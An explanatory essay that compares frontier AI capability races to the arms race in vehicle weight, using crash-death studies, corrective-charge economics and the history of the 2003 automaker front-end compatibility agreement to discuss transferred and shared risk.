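# AI capability races and the risk each developer puts on others: a comparison with heavy vehicles

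## How a sensible choice by each can leave everyone worse off

In an AI capability race, companies, and sometimes governments, try to build more capable AI before their rivals do. Capability means what an AI system can do, such as write software or answer a medical question, as distinct from how safely or reliably it does it. A developer that moves faster may win customers and investment, but it may also raise the risk to people who have no part in the race. Economists have measured a similar problem on roads, where a heavier car protects the people inside it and endangers the people it hits. The evidence on cars is much better than the evidence on AI.

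Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their main input is compute, the amount of computation that goes into training or running a model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same word for the chips, data centers and electricity behind that computation. A 2025 California law defines a frontier model partly by compute, with a threshold of 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations in training, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Orrick, 2025).

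### External cost and corrective charge

An external cost is harm that a choice does to other people and that the chooser does not pay for. The price of a heavy pickup covers steel, labor and the dealer's margin, but not the harm to the driver of a small car that the pickup may hit. If a driver knocks down a fence and pays for the repair, the cost is no longer external. Helbling (2010) notes in *What Are Externalities?*, an International Monetary Fund primer, that such side effects are sometimes tiny, and that the large ones are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

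AI development has everyday external costs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes households near data centers that pay more for power and water. In Ohio, the utility AEP told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers.

A corrective charge is a tax or fee equal to the external cost of a choice, so that the chooser takes that cost into account. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A buyer who values a heavy pickup at more than its price plus the charge can still buy one.

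### Two drivers

Suppose two drivers share a road, and each must buy either a light car or a heavy one. Each cares only about her own yearly loss, which is the expected harm from crashes plus any extra cost of the car. The numbers in this example are invented.

| A driver's own yearly loss | The other driver buys light | The other driver buys heavy |
|---|---|---|
| She buys light | 10 | 16 |
| She buys heavy | 7 | 12 |

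A heavy car cuts a driver's loss from 10 to 7 if the other driver buys light, and from 16 to 12 if the other driver buys heavy. Heavy is therefore the better choice either way. The other driver faces the same numbers, so both buy heavy and each loses 12. Each would have lost 10 if both had bought light cars. Neither can get back to a loss of 10 by acting alone, because a driver who returns to a light car while the other keeps a heavy one raises her own loss from 12 to 16. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

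The extra 2 is the cost of the bigger car. We assume that two heavy cars give each driver the same crash risk as two light ones, so the money buys no safety. In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) similarly argue that the main cost of a heavier American fleet is that the vehicles are more expensive to build and run, while total deaths may change little. They compare it to a stadium where everyone stands up to see better and ends up with the same view and sore legs. The assumption of equal crash risk is disputable, at least for light trucks, the US category that covers pickups, sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and minivans. In Resources' *Vehicular Brinksmanship*, the economist Shanjun Li cites a study in which Ted Gayer concluded that there would be substantially more road deaths if all vehicles were light trucks than if all were cars.

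Without a fee, a heavy car saves a driver 3 if the other car is light and 4 if it is heavy. A yearly fee above 4 on heavy cars therefore makes the light car the better choice in both cases. Both drivers then buy light cars, each loses 10, and neither pays the fee. If the fee is between 3 and 4, each driver does better by buying the type they expect the other to buy, so both could end up with light cars or both with heavy ones.

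A corrective charge in the strict sense would equal the harm a driver does to the other driver by choosing a heavy car, which is somewhat more than 4. If the other driver has a light car, their loss rises from 10 to 16, a harm of 6. If they have a heavy car, it rises from 7 to 12, a harm of 5. Either charge is enough to make a driver choose a light car instead. That is better for the two drivers together, since their combined loss rises with each heavy car, from 20 to 23 to 24.

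Real buyers differ, and a charge changes what only some of them buy. Li put the added risk to others from driving a light truck instead of a car at $2,444 over the life of the vehicle. He estimated that a purchase tax of that size would have cut 2006 sales of new light trucks by 12.3 percent and raised sales of new cars by 8.8 percent, so most truck buyers would still have bought a truck.

### How far past the best weight buyers go

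Buyers also choose among many weights, not just two as the two drivers did. Anderson and Auffhammer plot this choice with vehicle weight on the horizontal axis and dollars per mile on the vertical. One line shows the buyer's own cost of an extra pound, in steel, tires and fuel. A second, downward-sloping line shows the buyer's own benefit from that pound. Extra weight adds protection and cargo room, but each further pound is worth less as the vehicle gets harder to park and handle, and eventually the benefit falls below zero. Few drivers, they note, would want a 30-foot stretch limousine as their main car, for example. The buyer chooses the weight where the two lines cross, labeled W*.

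A third line includes the danger to other road users on top of the buyer's own cost. That danger rises roughly in proportion to weight, so each extra pound adds about the same external cost and the line runs a fixed distance above the buyer's cost line. It meets the benefit line at W**, the best weight for society as a whole. The buyer prefers a higher weight because she ignores the cost to others. The distance between the two cost lines, t*, is the corrective charge. A buyer who has to pay it faces the same costs as society, so she picks W** in her own interest.

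W** need not be the weight of the lightest car on sale. Up to W**, an extra pound is worth more to the buyer than it costs her and everyone else together. She still gains from the pounds between W** and W*, so she buys them, but they cost others more than she gains. If the lines are straight, the net waste is half the external cost of those pounds, because her gain offsets the other half.

CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, gives numbers for a diagram of this kind, using bananas instead of cars. Growers sell at $400 a ton and expand until growing one more ton costs them $400, which happens at 80,000 tons a year. When harm to others is counted too, growing more is worthwhile only up to 38,000 tons, where one more ton costs the growers themselves $295. A tax of $105 a ton leaves them $295 from each ton sold, so they stop at 38,000 tons even if they don't care about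 the harm to others.

### What "arms race" means on the road

White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, used "arms race" to describe families buying ever heavier vehicles to protect themselves in crashes, which endangered people in smaller ones. In this sense, an arms race is any contest in which each side buys protection that makes the other less safe, so much of the gain cancels out even though both have spent the money.

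The term can also have a stronger meaning, in which every heavy car on the road gives the next buyer a reason to choose an even heavier one. The example of the two drivers shows a weak version of this, since a heavy car saves 3 against a light one and 4 against a heavy one. Duong and Scott (2025) say in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* that there is very little evidence of this effect among real buyers. They estimate that if official safety ratings took account of weight, buyers would respond to 100 extra pounds in the typical car on the road by adding 7 pounds to their own. The effect would die out quickly, because those 7 pounds would lead to only another half pound. The two drivers' problem does not depend on this effect, because a heavy car was the better choice for each of them from the start.

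An article in Lawfare objects that calling AI development a "race" makes most readers assume a finish line. An essay in TIME points out that the payoff to one player can differ from the payoff to society, and that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft. The vehicle arms race has no finish line and no winner, so it is a better guide to the argument about AI than a sprint is. Researchers have built AI versions of the two-driver problem. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, unsafe development gives each of two companies a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other does.

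### Who bears the risk

Transferred risk is risk that a choice moves from the chooser to others. Heavier cars are a clear example. Anderson and Auffhammer estimate that 1,000 extra pounds in the striking vehicle raise the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent. An AI developer can also transfer risk by cutting testing short to release a model early. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. A developer that does not delay avoids that loss, but if people then use its model to make sexual images of someone without consent, the victim bears the harm.

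Shared risk falls on everyone, including whoever chooses to take it. A driver who takes an overheating truck into a long tunnel puts herself and everyone else in the tunnel at risk of a fire. The AI equivalent is a catastrophe in which people lose control of a powerful system. In Gan's model, such a catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake, whichever developer caused it.

Private risk falls only on whoever chooses to take it. A driver alone on an empty road who takes a bend too fast risks only her own life. A developer that skips precautions may see its project fail and lose what it had gained. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts from this case.

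The right remedy may depend on whether a race produces private, transferred or shared risk. Private risk does not justify a corrective charge, because the developer already bears the harm. For transferred risk, the charge should equal the whole harm to others. For shared risk, it need only cover the part the developer does not already bear, but a court or tax office may be unable to collect it after a catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not restrain every developer without a charge. If a rival's system would bring the same ruin, waiting gives no protection, so the size of the ruin does not affect the decision about when to deploy. This assumes that the rival will press ahead regardless, which an agreement between them would try to change. Tan's remedies are liability for the developer and a rule that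 makes the winner share the prize. Theorists also disagree about how much the distinction between these risks matters, since Han and colleagues got the same results whether a setback hit one developer or spread to the others in the race.

### The comparison and its doubtful entries

The parallel between heavy vehicles and capable AI models pairs off as follows.

| On the road | In AI |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | AI model |
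| Weight | Capability |
| Occupants | Developer |
| Other road users | The public |

Nobody seems to have published work on this parallel. The closest is *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry. Nader's book argued that safety should include harm to pedestrians. The 2026 paper is about what counts as safety and does not discuss vehicle weight.

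The comparison between weight and capability is the most doubtful part of the analogy. Anyone can weigh a car, but Bengio and colleagues call research on how to measure AI capabilities immature and fragmented. Compute is easier to count, but developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a threshold on training compute does not cover that. It is also unclear whether danger rises with capability, whereas physics makes a heavier car more dangerous to others. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives an example where it does, since better recognition of objects in images also improves surveillance. A more capable model might equally help people find and repair dangerous faults. Whether greater capability increases or reduces danger depends a lot on what the capability is and who gets to use it.

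A heavier car makes its occupants physically safer, whereas a more capable model brings its developer money and a stronger position. The developer's own staff are no safer from a catastrophe than anyone else. With cars, the carmaker builds the product and the buyer decides how much danger to accept, but an AI developer does both.

Most other road users are drivers, who can respond to a heavy car by buying one themselves, but the public cannot respond to a frontier developer by training a rival model. In this respect the public is more like pedestrians than drivers. In the two-driver example, the people who compete are also the people who get hurt. If the harm from AI fell wholly on outsiders, two developers could both gain from a race that hurt everybody else, and "everyone worse off" would be the wrong description. That description is accurate to the extent that developers share the risk.

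Competition also may not always push toward danger. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the product sellers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The language model provider may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefit of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the provider's position whenever other firms build on their models.

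## How much danger a heavier vehicle adds for others

A government that wants to charge for vehicle weight has to know how much harm an extra pound does to other people. Economists can estimate this from American police reports on millions of crashes, which record who died and which vehicles collided. The best-tested estimate, by Anderson and Auffhammer, is that each extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of a death by 47 percent.

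### Looking up the weights

Their 2011 working paper uses police-reported crashes from Florida, Kansas, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri, Ohio, Washington and Wyoming, in various years from 1989 to 2005. Police in these states usually record the vehicle identification number, and the two economists used its first nine characters to look up curb weight, which is a vehicle's weight without passengers or cargo. The lookup worked for about 64 percent of vehicles. After excluding heavy trucks and anything built before 1981, they had 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes for which they knew both weights.

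Each vehicle appears in the data twice, once as the "striking" vehicle and once as the "struck" one, whoever was at fault. The sample behind the 47 percent figure has 2.8 million entries, and somebody died in 0.23 percent of the struck vehicles. Another 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle added 0.11 percentage points, increasing the number of struck vehicles with a death from 23 to about 34 in every 10,000. The risk rises almost in a straight line with the striking vehicle's weight.

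In the version published in 2014, Anderson and Auffhammer give a range of 40 to 50 percent. The eight states don't seem to be unusual. When they ran the same analysis on a smaller random sample of crashes nationwide, they got 40 percent. The effect on serious injuries was weaker, at 20 percent per 1,000 pounds.

### Heavy vehicles or aggressive drivers

People who buy heavy vehicles may also drive differently. This would make the estimate too high only if they had worse crashes, for example because they drove faster. Having more ordinary crashes would not inflate it, because the analysis starts from crashes that have already happened.

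Anderson and Auffhammer first accounted for the weather, the hour, the kind of road, the city, seat belts, and the age and sex of both drivers. Their estimate of the added danger to people in the other vehicle barely changed, rising from 46 to 47 percent. Their estimate of how well a vehicle's weight protects its own occupants roughly doubled. Older drivers tend to own heavier vehicles and are more likely to die in a crash, which had hidden part of the protection. This doesn't distort the estimate of danger to others because, they argue, heavy vehicles aren't especially likely to crash into older drivers.

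Crashes between two vehicles within 200 pounds of each other help test whether aggressive drivers explain the 47 percent increase. If they did, a crash between two heavy vehicles would involve two aggressive drivers, and an extra 1,000 pounds in both vehicles might be associated with as much as 94 percent more deaths. The extra weight was associated with 2 percent fewer deaths, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for an increase of about 15 percent, far below 94 percent.

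Sturdier construction in heavy vehicles could still have masked the effect of bad driving. Government crash tests can help check this, because they run vehicles into a concrete barrier with a dummy at the wheel. An extra 1,000 pounds went with a 3 percent higher head-injury score, a difference that was again indistinguishable from zero. Heavy vehicles therefore don't seem to be much sturdier in this kind of crash, so sturdiness could have masked little of the effect of bad driving.

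Another check compared lighter and heavier versions of the same model, since carmakers' redesigns can change a car's weight. The Honda Civic, for example, gained 457 pounds between 1989 and 2005 and presumably kept attracting much the same kind of buyer. This comparison gave an increase of 58 percent per 1,000 pounds, while the usual method gave 47 percent on the same crashes. The margin of error around the 58 percent estimate runs from roughly 33 to 83 percent, so the two results are compatible.

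Passengers add weight too, about 164 pounds each with clothes and belongings. The economists compared vehicles with the same empty weight but different numbers of people inside, and found that 1,000 pounds of people raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by 46 percent. This is weak evidence by itself, because someone with a full car may drive differently and the margin of error runs from under 10 percent to over 80 percent. But the comparison doesn't rely on differences in the vehicles' own weight, and its result is almost the same as the main estimate. For aggressive driving to explain all of these results, it would have to mimic the effect of weight in several unrelated ways.

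The evidence that light trucks endanger others for reasons besides their weight is less certain. People hit by a light truck died more often than people hit by a car of the same weight, and the difference equaled 40 percent of the average death rate. The tall, stiff front ends of light trucks could explain this, but so could differences in who chooses to drive them, and none of these checks can separate the two explanations. Anderson and Auffhammer left this extra danger out of their cost totals.

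The danger also seems to have shrunk as vehicles have improved. Duong and Scott studied Texas crashes of vehicles from model years 2015 to 2019 and found that the risk of death rose 31 percent for each extra 1,000 pounds. Deaths were rarer than in the older data, occurring in 0.11 percent of vehicles, so the extra weight added only 0.034 percentage points, less than a third of the 0.11-point increase in the older data.

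### From a death rate to a yearly cost

To turn the death rate into money, Anderson and Auffhammer imagine a driver who buys a vehicle of the average weight for model year 2005, 3,616 pounds, instead of the 1989 average, 2,953 pounds. The difference is 663 pounds. The yearly cost to other people is

added chance of a death per 1,000 pounds × thousands of extra pounds × yearly chance of a crash × value of a life

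or, with their numbers,

0.0011 × 0.663 × 0.0365 × $5,800,000 ≈ $154.

The first two numbers multiply to 0.00073, the added chance that a crash kills someone in the other vehicle. A vehicle had a 3.65 percent chance of crashing with another vehicle in a given year, so the added chance of a death is 0.000027 a year, or one extra death a year for every 37,600 such vehicles. The last number is the value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used at the time. If a million people would each pay $5.80 to eliminate a one-in-a-million chance of dying, they would together pay $5.8 million to prevent one expected death.

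The formula assigns heavy and light vehicles the same chance of crashing, so its result is probably too low, because heavy vehicles take longer to stop and are harder to maneuver. Earlier studies found that light trucks were 13 to 45 percent more likely than cars to collide with another vehicle, although some of the gap may be because careless drivers are more likely to buy light trucks.

Across every vehicle in the country, the $154 adds up to $35 billion a year, or $38 billion with three-vehicle crashes included. Both figures come from the working paper and cover the weight that vehicles had gained since 1989. The larger totals are instead measured from the lightest mass-produced car, at 1,850 pounds. Compared with that car, the average 2005 vehicle costs other people about $411 a year. The totals are somewhat lower in the published version, which uses crashes up to 2008, according to Anderson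 and Auffhammer's abstract and their article in ACCESS Magazine.

| Yearly cost to others, compared with an 1,850-pound car | 2011 working paper | 2014 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the other vehicle, two-vehicle crashes | $93 billion | $79 billion |
| The same, plus larger crashes and the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | $151 billion | $136 billion |

The totals in the lower row include many deaths that a lighter fleet would also have caused. In the working paper, $49.4 billion of the $151 billion is the cost of all 8,523 deaths in 2005 among pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others outside cars and light trucks, whatever the weight of the vehicle that hit them. The article in ACCESS Magazine still calls the whole $136 billion, or $586 per vehicle, the external cost of vehicle weight. The cost of each added pound is more useful for setting a charge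 on weight, and it comes to about $233 a year for every extra 1,000 pounds, based on the working paper's numbers.

Newer numbers would roughly halve that. Duong and Scott's 0.034 percentage points, combined with their crash chance of 3.1 percent a year and value of life of $10.7 million, give about $113 a year per 1,000 pounds, even though the value of a life has nearly doubled. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since many people still drive older cars that protect them less well than those in the Texas sample.

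### Trucks in place of cars

White's 2002 working paper compares vehicles by type instead of by weight, using a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 that includes about 131,000 two-vehicle crashes with at least one car. She estimated how often people in the car died when the other vehicle was another car, an SUV, or a pickup or van, and did the same for people in the other kinds of vehicle and for pedestrians and cyclists. She then asked what would happen if cars replaced every pickup and van in the country.

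She estimates that other people would have 3,695 fewer fatal crashes a year, including 1,445 fewer for people in cars, 25 fewer for people in SUVs, and 2,225 fewer for pedestrians and cyclists. The people who used to ride in the pickups and vans would have 1,435 more. Pickups and vans therefore caused about 2.6 fatal crashes among other people for each one they prevented among their own occupants.

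Her results for SUVs point the other way, but they deserve very little weight. Replacing all SUVs with cars would prevent 796 fatal crashes for others but add 1,819 among former SUV occupants, so SUVs would appear to save lives overall. The sample had only 16 two-vehicle crashes in which someone in an SUV died. The calculation also uses a figure of 4,167,000 SUV crashes a year, while a footnote in the same paper gives 580,000. The country had 14.7 million registered SUVs, so the larger number would mean that more than one in four crashed every year. With the smaller number, the added fatal crashes among former SUV occupants fall to about 230, and SUVs appear to be a danger overall.

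The numbers for pickups and vans have a similar mismatch, and correcting it would more than double the ratio of 2.6. A different problem exaggerates the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. White estimated that replacing pickups, vans and SUVs with cars would prevent nearly half of the 6,000 or so pedestrian and cyclist deaths a year, but based on her other numbers, it should prevent roughly a fifth. Those vehicles were in about a quarter of the crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, and she estimated that each such crash was about twice as likely to kill as one with a car.

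The version that White published in 2004 is a better guide. She finds at least 4.3 fatal crashes among others for each one that the occupants of large vehicles avoid. She also estimates that replacing a million cars with light trucks kills 34 to 93 more people outside the trucks each year, at an annual cost of $242 million to $652 million, or $242 to $652 per truck.

Li (2012) arrived at a lower figure in *Traffic safety and vehicle choice*, even though he counted severe injuries as well as deaths. He estimated that a truck imposes $2,444 in costs on others over its lifetime, or about $163 a year if it lasts 15 years. He also estimated that a purchase tax of that size would have prevented 204 "equivalent" deaths in 2006, or 0.5 percent of the national total. He explains in his Resources article that 20 incapacitating injuries count as one equivalent death. The number is small partly because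 most truck buyers would have paid the tax and still bought a truck. White's estimate is in the thousands because it assumes that every pickup and van on the road is replaced.

### Whether a heavier fleet saves lives

Estimating the effect of one heavy vehicle on others is not enough to show what happens when the whole fleet gets heavier. Carmakers had responded to federal fuel economy standards by making lighter cars, and in 1989 the economist Robert Crandall and the policy researcher John Graham argued that this had caused 2,200 to 3,900 additional deaths over ten years. They used national death totals and average car weights over time. Ahmad and Greene (2005), in *Effect of Fuel Economy on Automobile Safety*, thought these data probably held very little information on the question, because the standards applied to new vehicles in only four of the years covered.

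Douglas Coate and James VanderHoff made a similar case for light trucks in Regulation (2001). They used state figures from the 1990s to argue that the growing number of SUVs and light trucks had reduced deaths. White objected that airbags, anti-lock brakes and seat belt laws had spread in the same years, so researchers doing this kind of study could credit trucks with lives that safety equipment had saved.

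Small cars can be wrongly blamed for pedestrian deaths in the same way. In *A Dissent on Safety Issues*, which disagreed with part of a National Research Council report on fuel economy standards, Greene and Keller pointed out that pedestrian deaths are most concentrated in dense cities, where small vehicles are also most common. A simple comparison of places would make small vehicles look dangerous to pedestrians, when there may be more deaths in cities because more people walk there.

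White gives an example of how both sides could be right. Suppose a town has 1,000 vehicles, each with a 2 percent chance of a crash in a given year. Every crash involves two vehicles, so the town averages 10 crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if there is one of each. These amounts are invented. If 40 percent of the vehicles are heavy and they meet at random, the town can expect 3.6 crashes between light vehicles, 1.6 between heavy ones and 4.8 mixed ones. They cost $54, $16 and $120, or $190 in all.

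| Share of heavy vehicles | Yearly cost of crashes |
|---|---|
| 0% | $150 |
| 20% | $180 |
| 40% | $190 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 80% | $150 |
| 100% | $100 |

If h is the share of heavy vehicles, the cost is 150 + 200h − 250h² dollars. It peaks at 40 percent and doesn't return to its starting level until 80 percent. A researcher who watched the town go from 20 to 40 percent heavy vehicles would conclude that they increase deaths, while one who watched it go from 60 to 80 percent would conclude that they reduce them.

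The town's cost is low when every vehicle is heavy only if two heavy vehicles do less harm to each other than two light ones. Anderson and Auffhammer's data on crashes between vehicles of equal weight suggest that they don't. If both kinds of crash cost $15, the town's total cost rises from $150 when all vehicles are light to a peak of $200 when half are heavy, then falls back to $150 when all are heavy, leaving the town no safer than it was at the start.

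Ted Gayer's results are even less favorable to an all-truck fleet. As Li reports in Resources, Gayer found that in fatal crashes between a light truck and a car, the truck's driver was 0.3 to 0.7 times as likely to die as the car's driver. But light trucks crashed more often, which canceled their safety advantage.

The peak in the middle also depends on the assumption that a mixed crash in the town does twice as much harm as the average of the other two kinds. Anderson and Auffhammer's straight-line estimates don't include this extra harm, because the added danger to people in the light vehicle is about as large as the added protection for people in the heavy one. By their estimates, a mixed fleet would have about as many deaths as a uniform one, though more of the dead would be in the lighter vehicles.

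Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion*, found that fuel economy standards lowered the average weight of vehicles and also spread the weights further apart. The wider spread raised deaths, but the lower average reduced them by more. They concluded that the standards saved lives overall, whereas Crandall and Graham had argued that the standards increased deaths.

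The design of a fuel economy standard may determine whether it increases traffic deaths. In *Fuel Economy and Safety*, Jacobsen (2013) accounted for different kinds of drivers choosing different kinds of vehicles. He found that the American standards, which were less strict for light trucks than for cars, did harm worth 33 cents for each gallon of gasoline they saved. Under two alternative designs, the change in deaths was close to zero. In an earlier version of the study, he favored either a single standard for cars and trucks or one that varied with a vehicle's footprint, roughly the area between its wheels.

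### Wasted money more than extra deaths

These studies suggest that the average weight of the fleet has a modest effect on the number of deaths, while differences in weight between vehicles have a large effect on who dies. In Anderson and Auffhammer's main estimate, 1,000 extra pounds add 0.11 percentage points to the chance of a death in the other vehicle and subtract 0.10 points from the chance of one in the heavier vehicle. In their ACCESS Magazine article, they call added weight a "zero sum game" for safety. Because the two effects nearly cancel out, they argue that a heavier fleet mainly wastes money.

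Serious injuries fit that description less well. An extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of serious injury by 0.7 percentage points for people in the other vehicle and lowers it by 0.9 points for the vehicle's own occupants, so on these figures a heavier fleet might have slightly fewer serious injuries. However, the estimate for the vehicle's own occupants is less reliable because it depends more on who is driving.

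Given the zero-sum result, most of the $35 billion a year is risk that drivers of heavier vehicles transfer to one another and, above all, to people in lighter ones. At $5.8 million per death, $35 billion equals about 6,000 deaths, but returning the whole fleet to its 1989 weight would not necessarily save 6,000 lives a year. The calculation makes one vehicle lighter at a time while all the others stay as they are, and it leaves out the protection that the lighter vehicle's own occupants would lose.

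Drivers also pay for the extra weight, though some of that money buys cargo room and other things they want. Among 2005 models, vehicles that weighed 1,000 pounds more got about 4.5 fewer miles per gallon, so a 663-pound difference corresponds to about 3 fewer. Someone who drives 11,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon instead of 23 buys about 72 more gallons of gasoline, and also pays for a vehicle that costs more to build.

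## Safer front ends and the people they left out

The harm a heavy vehicle does also depends on where it hits. The front of a car has a crumple zone, which folds in a head-on crash and absorbs energy that would otherwise reach the people inside. The strong parts of older SUVs and pickups were often too high to hit this zone, so the truck rode up over the car's hood. In a side crash, the truck's front end could strike the car driver's head. Engineers use the term crash compatibility for how evenly two colliding vehicles share the damage. Hakim (2003) reported in the New York Times article *Automakers Agree to Voluntary Rules for S.U.V. Safety* that, according to regulators, the force from light trucks was centered four to eight inches higher than the force from cars.

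In December 2003, the companies that sold nearly all new vehicles in the United States promised to align the heights of their vehicles' front ends by September 2009. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, helped broker the commitment. The joint announcement, published by The Auto Channel as *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment* (2003), estimated that better-matched front ends would reduce occupant deaths by 16 to 28 percent.

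*Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012) describes two ways to comply, both based on a band 16 to 20 inches above the ground, where cars have their bumpers. A carmaker can position a light truck's main energy-absorbing structure so that at least half of it overlaps at least half of the band. If the structure is too high for that, the carmaker can attach a second one, sometimes called a blocker beam, that reaches down at least to the bottom of the band. Neither option requires a lighter vehicle or a lower hood. Carmakers could also exempt a vehicle if they decided that the change would severely compromise its usefulness.

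### Why the carmakers agreed

For years, executives refused to admit there was a problem. In 1997, Ford's chairman, Alexander Trotman, compared a crash between a car and an SUV to two rocks smashing together and said little could be done, according to Hakim. By 2003, Jeffrey Runge, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had warned the companies that the government would impose rules if necessary. In a speech that January, *Meeting the Safety Challenge* (Runge, 2003), he told the industry that the government would always prefer "voluntary brilliance to enforced compliance".

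The Senate was also about to hold a hearing. Two weeks before it, the carmakers' main lobbying group wrote to Runge and promised to work toward voluntary standards. Some executives told Hakim that they had little choice and thought it better to get credit for the changes. At the hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *SUV Safety* (2003), Runge told the senators that when a pickup hit the side of a car, 39 car drivers died for every pickup driver.

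Carmakers also needed to agree on a common height, which gave them a practical reason to act together. Volkswagen had data on how well its vehicles lined up with one another, but IIHS's president, Brian O'Neill, told Hakim that there was no guarantee they would line up with Fords. A joint commitment also meant that no company would raise its costs alone. Automotive Fleet put the expected cost at $300 or more per vehicle, although some of that money paid for better protection in side crashes, which buyers may want for themselves.

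Lowering a beam probably takes away little or no protection from the people in a truck. Softening the truck's stiff frame might take away more, and Hakim described that as the most complex issue the industry planned to address. Carmakers adopted criteria for front ends that covered height but not stiffness, so they seem to have started with the change that would reduce their own customers' protection the least.

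Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA who led the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought the plan was a way to avoid regulation. In *Auto Industry's Voluntary Safety Program for SUVs is a Ploy* (Claybrook, 2003), she predicted that the companies would go back to business as usual once public pressure faded. She wrote this in February, before the companies had set any deadlines, and she turned out to be wrong, because by model year 2010 they had certified all the light trucks the commitment covered. But she also objected that nobody outside the industry would check the results, and the companies did certify their own vehicles.

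### How much the new front ends helped

Greenwell, who worked at NHTSA, compared the last three model years of each light truck before certification with the first three afterward. Deaths among people in the cars that these trucks hit fell by 8 percent, from 48.7 to 44.8 a year per million registered trucks. SUVs became 17 percent less deadly, while pickups became 5 percent more deadly, a change small enough to be chance. Greenwell could not explain why the two differed. The overall drop was 13 percent when the front of a truck hit the side of a car, where he had expected the biggest benefit. He concluded that the evidence was too weak to say for certain that the commitment had saved lives.

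IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports a much bigger improvement. It covers crashes between two vehicles that were each one to four years old. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of more than 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. In 2017–22, they were only 20 percent more likely. Pickups improved less, going from two and a half times as deadly as cars to slightly less than twice as deadly.

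IIHS gives much of the credit to the new front ends, along with stronger cars and side airbags. The dates suggest the front ends explain only a small part of this drop. In the 2011–16 sample, only vehicles from model years 2007 to 2009 could have had the old design. They would make up about a quarter of the sample if every model year were equally common. Some large SUVs, such as the Chevrolet Tahoe and Suburban, had also met the criteria since 2007. But in IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019), the institute's Joe Nolan thought compatibility had kept improving long after the commitment because the smallest cars protected people better.

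Comparisons between vehicles of the same weight are better evidence that design matters. In 2000–01, crashes with SUVs weighing 3,000 to 3,499 pounds killed 44 people in cars and minivans for every million of those SUVs registered for a year. Automotive Fleet reports that by 2008–09 the rate had dropped to 16, slightly below the 17 for cars and minivans of the same weight. Cars had also become less deadly to one another, but Greenwell notes that the decline was steeper for SUVs and pickups.

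Anderson and Auffhammer found that light trucks were deadlier than cars of equal weight, but could not tell whether the vehicles or their drivers were responsible. Later data suggest that the vehicles were responsible for much of the difference. IIHS found that in 2013–16, among vehicles of 3,500 to 4,000 pounds, SUVs were slightly less deadly to car drivers than cars were, and pickups were 23 percent deadlier. Pickups of all weights were two and a half times as deadly as cars, so most of the extra danger they still posed probably came from their weight.

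### Where extra weight stops protecting

The 2025 IIHS study also estimated the effect of adding 500 pounds to a vehicle, separately for vehicles above and below the study's average weight of 4,000 pounds. The table gives the change in driver deaths per million registered vehicle years.

| Vehicle that gains 500 pounds | Its own driver | Driver of a car it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | less than 1 more |
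| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

Extra weight in a light car saves far more drivers than it kills, but in a heavy pickup it does almost nothing for the driver and kills people in cars. Anderson and Auffhammer found instead that the danger to others and the protection for the buyer roughly cancel out at any weight. Sam Monfort, who led the IIHS study, points out that heavier-than-average vehicles are more likely to hit something lighter. Their drivers already have the advantage, so more weight adds little protection. Better airbags have also reduced the benefit of sitting in a larger vehicle.

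The estimates may not measure the effect of weight alone. They are rates per registered vehicle, so they also depend on how far and how fast people drive. If owners of heavier pickups drive more miles, some of the 7 extra deaths would be due to the extra driving rather than the weight. But if the pattern holds, a charge that rises by the same amount with every pound would be too high for light cars and too low for heavy pickups.

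Newer figures show how much else matters besides weight. In IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), very large pickups had 24 deaths among their own drivers and 110 among drivers of other vehicles per million registered vehicle years, compared with averages of 37 and 53 for all vehicles. But the death rate for drivers of other vehicles was also high for large cars, at 107, and only 26 for large luxury SUVs. The large cars include high-powered versions of the Dodge Charger, and IIHS thinks muscle cars are dangerous mainly because of how people drive them.

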